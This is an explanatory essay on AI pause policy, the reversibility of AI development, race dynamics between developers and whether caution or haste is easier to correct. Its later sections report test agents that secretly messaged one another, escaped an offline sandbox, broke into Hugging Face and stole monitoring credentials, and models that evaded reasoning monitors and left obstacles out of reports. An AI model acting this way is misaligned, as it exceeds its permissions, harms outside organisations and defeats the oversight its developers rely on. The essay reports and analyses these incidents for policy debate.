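| Rule for ending the pause | Still in force after 10 years | Still in force after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
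| Either government can end it | 12% | 0.2% |
| Both must agree to end it | 90% | 74% |

The pause would probably collapse within four years if either government could leave on its own, which may be too soon for safety research to achieve much. If both had to agree to end it, the pause would very likely outlast the decade Holliday and Fithian have in mind. Real governments would influence each other, so the difference between the two rules might be smaller. A compromise would be to require both to agree during the first few years and let either one leave after that.

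Negotiators could also state in advance what would have to happen before training resumed. Barnett's objection shows why the condition shouldn't be proof that AI is safe. A measurable condition would be better, such as a test that catches nine out of ten models deliberately trained to hide a harmful goal. Meeting it wouldn't guarantee safety, because a model that developed such a goal by accident might be harder to catch, but both sides could tell whether researchers had met it.

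If researchers learn nothing during a pause, an expiry date lets training resume while it is as dangerous as before, whereas a condition for lifting the pause could keep it in place for ever. Negotiators could combine the two by setting a date on which the pause ends unless an independent panel reports that the condition is still unmet and both governments vote to continue. That would make a permanent pause less likely, but either government could then end the pause and restart the race by voting no.

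## Can AI development be undone once it has happened?

A government that lifts a pause too early can impose another, but it may also want to undo what developers built in the meantime. This table lists six things people might try to reverse.

| What people would reverse | What they would have to do | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| The release of a hosted model, which runs only on its developer's computers | Switch off access | One company |
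| The publication of a model's weights | Find and delete every copy | Everyone who has a copy |
| The spread of a training method | Stop people from using or passing on what they know | Every capable research group |
| The growth of computing capacity | Find the chips, then dismantle or guard them | Governments and data-centre owners |
| The use of AI in institutions | Restore the staff, skills and procedures that AI replaced | Each institution |
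| The loss of control over a system that resists | Overpower or outwit the system | Anyone still able to |

Reversal does not get steadily harder down the table. A company can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but it may be impossible to regain control of a system far more capable than people. Between these extremes, governments would probably find it easier to dismantle the largest data centres than to recall one popular published model.

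### Withdrawing a hosted model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model at the end of September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. The release was easy to cancel because no customers depended on the model yet. Withdrawing a model already in use is more disruptive, but the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that it is possible.

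OpenAI did not undo the training, however. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal story, says the company expected to train the model's base further with reinforcement learning and use it to create new GPT-6 models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra was developed from the same base.

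The new model had a similar fault. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. To reverse the training of GPT-6.1, OpenAI would have to delete the base model and every saved copy. It could do that quickly, though it would lose the money it spent on training, and its engineers would still know how to make another.

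### Published weights and known methods

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much harder it is to withdraw a model once its weights are public. Its Chinese developer published the weights in January 2025 and also offered the model as a chatbot. Within days Italy's privacy regulator ordered the chatbot blocked, but it could not recall the downloaded copies of the weights. In February the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had altered to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

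Controls on chips would not solve this. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so nine Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, enough to run R1 without any inspector knowing. The agreement does not provide for recalling models of this kind.

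Training methods are also hard to suppress. OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length in September 2024 and kept the details of its method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained its R1 model to do something similar, and other researchers soon reproduced parts of the work on a small scale.

People sometimes forget how to make things. By the 2000s American engineers no longer knew how to produce Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads, and needed years to relearn it, because they had few records and most of the people who had made it were gone. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this way, since designing them requires skills that nobody has fully written down. Training the largest models probably requires some unwritten skill too,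 but much of the method is in published papers and code, which people could use long after today's experts have retired.

### Chips and institutions

Chips are easier to control than knowledge because large numbers of them need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Once inspectors found a data centre, dismantling it would be an ordinary engineering job.

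Persuading companies to dismantle their data centres would be hard, because when one company no longer needs its chips, another usually wants them. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic arranged to use the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's AI company. No government has yet dismantled a major data centre to limit AI.

Removing AI from an institution can be easy at first. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive admitted quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. It could do so because many people still knew how to do the job. A hospital that had spent twenty years relying on AI to read its scans might have to train new radiologists before it could stop using AI.

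Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not by itself mean a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only if humanity has no meaningful influence over its long-term future and no realistic way to regain it. This could happen gradually, without any disaster, while people remained alive and prosperous. An institution can reduce the danger by paying some staff to keep practising the work that AI does. This spending has option value because it preserves the choice to return that work to people.

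### Have people ever given up a useful technology?

Governments might be able to reverse AI development but not want to lose its benefits. Societies have given up working technologies of great economic or military use before, though these cases are not close matches for AI.

Chlorofluorocarbons such as Freon were used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam all over the world by the 1980s. Governments agreed to cut production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and later agreed to end it, because the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Almost all production has since stopped. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned chemicals were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Governments could give up these chemicals because manufacturers had developed substitutes and scientists could detect cheating by sampling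 the air. The damage is taking longer to reverse, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction, workers had dismantled them by 1991, and international inspectors later checked that the programme had ended. By the time the bombs were dismantled, South Africa had withdrawn its troops from the war in Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so the weapons had lost much of their purpose. South Africa also kept the enriched uranium, which is the hardest part of a simple bomb to make.

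For many businesses, today's models might be an adequate substitute for more advanced AI. But a government that relied on advanced AI to match a hostile rival would be in a very different position from South Africa when it gave up its nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have cut their nuclear arsenals heavily since the Cold War, but neither has given them up. By 1996, Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory, even though Russia kept its own. However, Ukraine had never had the codes to launch them.

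### Yudkowsky on irretrievable projects

Reversal would be harder still if an AI system resisted it. Sienicki and Sienicki identify three obstacles to relying on an off switch: the system may run in many places, people may depend on it, and they may not detect the problem in time. The first two result from steps higher in the table, copying a model and building institutions around it, so those steps also make a later loss of control harder to reverse. OpenAI contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody has yet had to regain control of a system that could outthink its developers.

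In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that building superintelligence is one of the projects that allow no repair after launch. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work.

His first example is Viking 1, a spacecraft that had been working on Mars for six years. NASA had designed it to receive new software by radio, so engineers could correct some mistakes from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more corrections. Similarly, an AI developer's power to retrain a model or shut it down can't fix a failure that takes that power away.

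Testing beforehand may not be enough either. NASA lost contact with another spacecraft, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the spacecraft in a vacuum chamber on Earth but could not reproduce those eleven months. Yudkowsky says the problem is worse for superintelligence, because researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. A weak system may behave well because it predicts that it would lose a fight. He compares relying on such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

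Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts that they will learn enough. He doesn't claim that every mistake would be fatal. He says a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed. He likewise argues that if people relied on several superintelligences to keep one another in check and that plan failed, nobody would survive to try another.

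His third example, the fall of France in 1940, shows a limit of the argument. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, and expected any German advance through the Ardennes forest to be slow enough for French troops to respond. The Germans got through too quickly, and France had no second chance. But Germany had only one chance too, and its plan worked. Having only one attempt means that a failure can't be corrected, but it doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky expects failure mainly because researchers understand AI systems far less well than NASA understood spacecraft, and people who are more optimistic about alignment dispute how much that matters.

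### When smaller failures come first

Gradualists reply that many smaller failures will come first, and that people can learn from them and repair the damage. Several researchers had made this argument before Yudkowsky's essay. Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that developers might catch a system attempting to take over and learn from the attempt. Either would give researchers evidence about the most dangerous behaviour while they could still correct it.

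The reply holds only if early failures are similar enough to later ones for the same repairs to work. If stronger systems become dangerous in ways that weaker ones never were, a long record of successful repairs would be falsely reassuring. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that the dispute is therefore about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, which the essay does not establish.

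OpenAI's recent models provide a little evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, the company created a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This looks like a successful repair after a survivable failure. But the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had trouble staying within its authorised scope, which was one reason OpenAI shelved it. Either the repair did not carry over to the new model or it had worked only on that test.

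A gradualist can fairly reply that OpenAI noticed the problem before releasing the model. But such problems will be harder to notice if models get better at hiding them. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Humanity could recover and learn from an AI accident that killed tens of millions of people, but the deaths would still be irreversible. In a clip that Shapira played on his show, the investor Paul Tudor Jones says that AI companies build something, break it and then improve it, as inventors always have, but that this time the failure could kill hundreds of millions of people. He says he asked people from four leading AI companies how the safety problem would be resolved, and that nearly all of them said society would act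 after accidents had killed 50 or 100 million people.

### Why stop before training?

Scher and colleagues want to stop training before dangerous systems exist because they do not expect people to be able to undo the consequences. They think the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a rule that took effect only after clear evidence of danger would come too late.

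They also argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Because setting the limit on training too high could be disastrous, they propose one that several developers had already exceeded by 2025. The limit also has to allow for better methods, which could make models trained within it considerably more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. The agreement is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, because once it can, superintelligence might follow within months or a few years.

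Training is also a good time to enforce a rule, because inspectors can visit a building with thousands of chips, whereas a finished model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fits on a portable drive. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting could make even this enforcement impossible if chips spread too widely or AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

They acknowledge that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence. Their rule would stop companies from training many models that would have been safe and useful. A less restrictive rule would let developers train a model on secure computers, test it and delete it if it failed. That would be enough if developers could trust the tests and keep the model secure, so the case for stopping before training is strongest if they can't.

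## Does slowing down hand the lead for good to less careful developers?

If one company or country stops training before dangerous systems exist, others may build those systems anyway. Critics of a slowdown often argue that it would let the least careful developer win. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A careful developer slows down.
2. A less careful rival does not.
3. The rival builds the most powerful AI first.
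4. The careful developer can never recover the lead.
5. The world is worse off than if nobody had slowed down.

Slowing down can hand the lead to less careful developers only if the careful developer loses progress by doing so. It may lose little if it only delays a release and keeps improving the model in private.

The rival has to keep up its pace without the leader's help. Followers can learn from the models that leaders release, for example by training their own models on those models' answers, a method called distillation. The Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies have tried to extract capabilities from its models. A follower that relied on copying would slow down too once it had caught up.

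A rival will arrive first only if the delay is longer than the careful developer's lead. A company that is six months ahead can wait two months and still be first.

A careful developer that slows down loses the lead irreversibly only if being first brings a lasting advantage, and often it doesn't. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. AI might be different if the leading developer's AI did all of the developer's research, so that its lead kept growing, or if the developer used AI to sabotage everyone else's work. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's claim that its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work, though that is well short of doing all the research. A developer would also lose its lead if it lost control of a superintelligence it had built.

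Whether slowing down leaves the world worse off depends on how much more careless the rival is. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if built in a hurry and 5 per cent if built slowly, while the rival's has a 20 per cent chance. Slowing down then lowers the overall risk only if the careful developer still has more than a two-thirds chance of arriving first. But if the rival's system also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, slowing down never raises the risk, even if the rival is certain to arrive first.

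### Companies and governments that use the argument

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, regardless of what its rivals did. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, traces this promise to the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the promise and introduced safety roadmaps that the company grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argued that one company pausing while the others race ahead does not make the world safer. The post accepts his reasoning and finds its soundness more worrying than hypocrisy would have been.

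OpenAI had already made a similar exception. According to Rodriguez, its 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it wants every company to be required to do. Anthropic does not commit to the second list if other companies ignore it. The policy also distinguishes a model's absolute risk from its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what other companies' models already pose.

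Marginal risk is the right measure for one company deciding alone, but it can mislead a whole industry. Suppose five companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If one withdrew, the others would still build much the same systems, and the chance might fall only to 19 per cent. Each company could honestly say that it added one percentage point, even though the whole 20 per cent would disappear if all five withdrew.

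The most quoted version of the argument is "You can't do safety from second place". According to Shapira, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said this on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord. When Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the remark in a list of complaints, Amodei replied at length. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, but maintained that a company is far better able to raise the whole industry's standards from the frontier.

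Amodei's own example only partly supports this. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. For this to work, Anthropic has to be a company that good researchers want to join, which is easier near the front. But Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic doesn't have to be first.

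American officials apply the argument to China. Fear of losing the American lead made Trump reluctant to add guardrails in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### How far ahead are the leaders?

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and an independent estimate is close to his. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models had published weights and the leading American ones did not, so this was also roughly the gap between open and closed models.

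These figures compare models that the public can use, so they miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic had its first models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use for hacking. Anyone who compared public models in May would have underestimated Anthropic's lead by several months. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

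The gaps also don't show how careful each developer is, how quickly followers would advance without a leader to copy, or whether a lead would start to grow once AI did most of the research. That last question matters most to the claim that a lost lead is lost for good. A steady seven-month gap over three years is consistent both with followers who can always keep up and with a leader who is about to pull away.

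The delay of Mythos is a small test of how much ground a developer loses by being cautious. Amodei says that by holding it back Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The loss was not permanent, as Alberto still named Anthropic in September as one of two companies that dominated the frontier. However, Anthropic delayed only the release, so it could continue its research and keep learning from the finished model. A long halt to training would probably set it back much further.

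### *Racing to Ruin*

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of how far such a race would go if nobody in it were reckless. Several teams each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's capabilities.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this as a game played over time. Two identical firms advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop, after which it can never restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while at least one firm is advancing, and the risk depends only on how far the leading firm has got.

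In a simple version, a firm's profit at any moment is

e^(α × own technology − β × rival's technology),

where α is how strongly a firm gains from its own progress and β is how strongly it loses from its rival's. A firm goes on as long as α is greater than the hazard, which is the rate at which the disaster arrives. Two firms that could commit to stop on the same date would go on only as long as α − β was greater than the hazard, because they would also count the harm they do to each other.

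For illustration only, suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows by about half each year (a continuous rate of 0.4).

| | Firms race | Firms agree on the best common date |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop after | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Hazard when they stop | 0.5 a year | 0.25 a year |
| Chance of disaster by then | 63% | 31% |

Racing doubles the chance of disaster even though both firms are rational, know the risk and can see everything the other does. Racing would be even more wasteful if β were 0.5, because each firm's progress would only cancel out the other's. The best common date would then be the first day, but the racing firms would still go on for four years because β doesn't affect their decision.

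If one firm stops alone after 2.3 years, its rival carries on to year four and the chance of disaster is still 63 per cent. The firm that stopped has given up profit without making anyone safer, which is the model's strongest support for Kaplan's reasoning. But the world is no worse off, because the two firms are equally careful. A firm may fear second place for commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

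After year four, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too. If each can see at once when the other stops, both stop without a treaty. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if news of a stop arrives slowly, racing for ever can become self-fulfilling, because a firm that stops falls behind while it waits for its rival to notice. In their numerical example, this happens when the news takes on average 15 times as long to arrive as the disaster would.

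Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic that will never stop, and that news of a stop takes on average twice as long to arrive as the disaster. By the paper's formulas, both firms race until disaster strikes if each gives the other less than about a 9 per cent chance of being rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop together or race for ever. At 50 per cent, two rational firms have at most about a 4 per cent chance of racing for ever. Faster news doesn't always help, because each firm also loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

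It is encouraging that this example requires little trust, but that is because both firms know a disaster is close. Real developers and governments disagree about the risk. A government that calls AI "almost completely good", as Trump does, believes it is still in the early part of the game, where it should carry on whatever its rival does. Evidence of danger might change its mind, but more trust would not.

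Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after everyone stops, as it would if existing models were already hazardous to run. In that case, a uniformly higher risk can make the race longer, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect by stopping.

### Slowing down together

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange.

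If every serious competitor slows down and can check that the others have too, the lost-lead argument fails at its second step, because no rival carries on. A joint cap on training might still let followers catch up with the leader, but not pass it. Developers outside the agreement and hidden projects could still take the lead, so the argument keeps some force.

Anthropic is willing to wait longer if its rivals must do the same. Its November plan includes a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei proposed, but the company wants Congress to impose the full 60 to 90 days, perhaps five times as long, on every leading developer.

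A company that slows down alone could also hope that others will follow, but rivals have little reason to copy a delay they cannot check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it postponed, or will see the new one. Anthropic had warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

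Domestic law could solve much of this problem among American companies. The opinion piece in the Financial Express argues that safety stops being a competitive disadvantage when the same rules apply to every frontier developer, but cautions that expensive rules could also protect the largest companies from smaller ones. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the United States also needs an agreement with Beijing.

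### The American and Chinese talks

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither statement mentioned the pace of development. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down appeals for closer cooperation.

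Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The agreement resembles a narrower one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

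None of this limits AI training or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. The United States still restricts China's access to the best chips. Amodei supports those restrictions because he thinks they let democracies negotiate from strength, but Chinese officials may see them as evidence that Washington wants to win the race rather than slow it.

A verified joint slowdown therefore looks unlikely in the next year, but the talks could make one easier later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when satellites let each side count the other's launchers. If the two countries now in talks learn to test models in similar ways, they will at least have something to measure. However, a gap like the nine years between the hotline and the treaty may be far too long for AI.

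### Racing also uses up something permanently

Supporters of caution can reply that racing is irreversible too, because it uses up the time in which an agreement is possible. Large training runs will become easier to hide as algorithms improve. If AI takes over AI research, a few weeks of cheating on an agreement could also matter more than a year of cheating would today. A country that races now and tries to negotiate later may find that nobody can verify the agreement it wants.

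This reply is strong against anyone who treats racing as a way to keep options open. It is weaker as an argument that governments must agree now, because some conditions for an agreement may improve as the danger becomes more obvious. The Hugging Face attack did more to bring about the current debate than years of warnings, and in *Racing to Ruin* the firms want to stop together only once the risk is high. Waiting for that point is dangerous, because it may come shortly before the catastrophe or be impossible to recognise.

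A lead is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halts its largest training runs for three months while it negotiates. If China refuses a deal and keeps up its pace, American developers can resume with about three months of their lead left. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the ability to resume might even help, because the threat of a renewed race could persuade both sides to stop earlier, although it could also prolong a race. The same three-month halt would be much riskier if the lead were only two months, or if the rival was about to automate its AI research.

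## Are errors of caution easier to correct than errors of haste?

An error of caution is holding back a technology that would have been safe enough to build, and an error of haste is building one that people should have held back. People who favour caution often argue that errors of caution are easier to correct. For example, a country that halts its training runs and later resumes them has corrected its decision to wait.

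People can correct either kind of mistake only under four conditions:

1. Someone is left to correct it.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. Those who notice it can act.
4. The loss does not grow beyond repair in the meantime.

This table applies the conditions to a catastrophic and a lesser example of each error.

| Condition | Haste: human extinction | Haste: AI agents break into companies | Caution: cures arrive five years late | Caution: a ban that never ends |
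|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is left | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody notices | Too late | Usually | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| Those who notice can act | No | Usually, with today's AI | If they can persuade governments | Perhaps not |
| The loss stays repairable | No | Mostly | For society, but not for those who die | Uncertain |

Nobody can correct a mistake that causes human extinction, which is why Yudkowsky treats superintelligence as a project that allows no repair. This gives caution a large advantage, but holding AI back could also end in extinction, for example if a pandemic that more advanced AI would have stopped killed everyone. The advantage therefore depends on extinction from holding AI back being less likely than extinction caused by AI.

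Smaller mistakes of either kind leave plenty of survivors, who can correct them only if they notice them and can act in time.

### What drug regulators can see

Drug regulators make errors of both caution and haste, and the two leave very different evidence. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and by late 1961 doctors had linked it to birth defects because so many babies had the same rare malformations. The harm from the painkiller Vioxx was harder to detect. Heart attacks are common, so no single patient's heart attack looked suspicious. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, five years after launch, when a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

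When a regulator wrongly withholds a drug, the victims die of the disease they already had. Doctors see no unusual pattern, and nobody can identify which patients the drug would have saved.

Researchers can still estimate the loss. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, reports an analysis of 21 cancer drugs by David Stewart, who headed medical oncology at the University of Ottawa. He estimated that for these drugs combined, 29 years of life were lost in North America and 260 worldwide for each hour that approval was delayed. At that rate, a year's delay would mean the loss of about 2.3 million years of life worldwide.

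That number probably overstates what faster approval would achieve. Stewart chose the drugs as illustrations, and such calculations usually assume that every patient who needs a drug will get it. Huseyin Naci of the London School of Economics led a study of cancer drugs that American regulators had approved early, on preliminary evidence. ecancer reports that early access gave patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life. Three drugs accounted for more than two-thirds of this gain, and most of the others extended life little or not at all.

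BioCentury's *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024) reports a much higher estimate of over 260,000 years of life gained from early approvals between 2006 and 2022. It calls that figure "far from firm" and almost certainly too low. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different patients and years, but they show how uncertain such estimates are even for existing, tested drugs.

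Researchers could calculate Stewart's figure only because regulators eventually approved the drugs and doctors learned what effects they had. If companies had abandoned the drugs, nobody would know how many people they might have saved. Some errors of caution therefore become visible only after someone corrects them. The cures that an AI pause might prevent are even harder to count, because there would be no drug to test.

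People sometimes notice an error of caution in time. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency created its accelerated approval route in 1992. These patients could see the delay because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. Comparisons between countries can also expose delays. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new drugs had reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States, which made the American delay hard to ignore.

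A pause in one country would allow the same comparison, since its citizens could see what AI was doing for people elsewhere, but a worldwide pause would not. This is awkward for supporters of an international agreement, because the arrangement that best prevents a rival from taking the lead also makes an error of caution hardest to detect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an error of haste that people survived and tried to correct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was using a test called ExploitGym on a highly capable research model that had fewer safeguards than its public models. Each task asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

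The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software. They then used Artifactory to get online. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for answers on other companies' computers. They found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, combined them with unknown security flaws, and broke in on 11 July.

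Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Some agents refused to take part. The attack didn't improve the agents' test scores. Most agents already had the correct answer, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

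People missed several chances to stop this. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

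Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, three days before OpenAI's alert led to a full investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI says the system it uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running that system on these tests.

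After the attack, OpenAI paused some training, locked away the research model's weights, and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It told staff to halt an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. It also began training models to stop and report when a task is impossible, after finding that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules. Other organisations learned from the attack too. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks restricted what their own agents could access and how long they could run.

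A similar but much smaller incident happened on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored web pages. When its search tool returned useless results, it found a gap in the network controls and sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI said its training had correctly penalised the behaviour, so fixing the rewards was not enough to prevent it.

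This time people noticed the problem almost at once but could not act as quickly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and somebody took more than two hours to stop it by hand.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, rightly concludes that the improvements made in August were insufficient, but OpenAI still responded much better in September than in the summer. It stopped the agent within hours and before any serious harm was done, whereas in the summer about eight weeks passed between the first signs and the investigation that ended the attack.

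It is less clear how many other incidents people missed. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune (2026) notes that the company limited them to the events of a single week. The Straits Times reports that, in a separate review, the two organisations found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

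By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) says the company was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, which could take months. The attack on Hugging Face was the worst case it had found. Errors of haste can therefore go unnoticed for a long time too, although they usually leave records that investigators can search, unlike a cure that nobody developed.

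Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes these events as a significant loss of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes his warning that they could easily happen in financial markets as well. The most worrying detail for anyone relying on correction is that the agents obtained credentials from the monitoring tool when they were only trying to pass a test. A more capable system trying to avoid detection could have used similar access to disable monitoring, leaving people unable to notice the problem or act on it.

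### Acting before the loss grows

People who notice an error of haste may be unable to correct it, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* predicts little action for now, since companies will not restrain themselves and governments will use national security as an excuse.

People who notice an error of caution may face wary officials and governments that cannot agree to end a pause, but AI companies would be powerful allies. The people whom a missing cure would have saved could not join them, because they would not know that the cure would have saved them.

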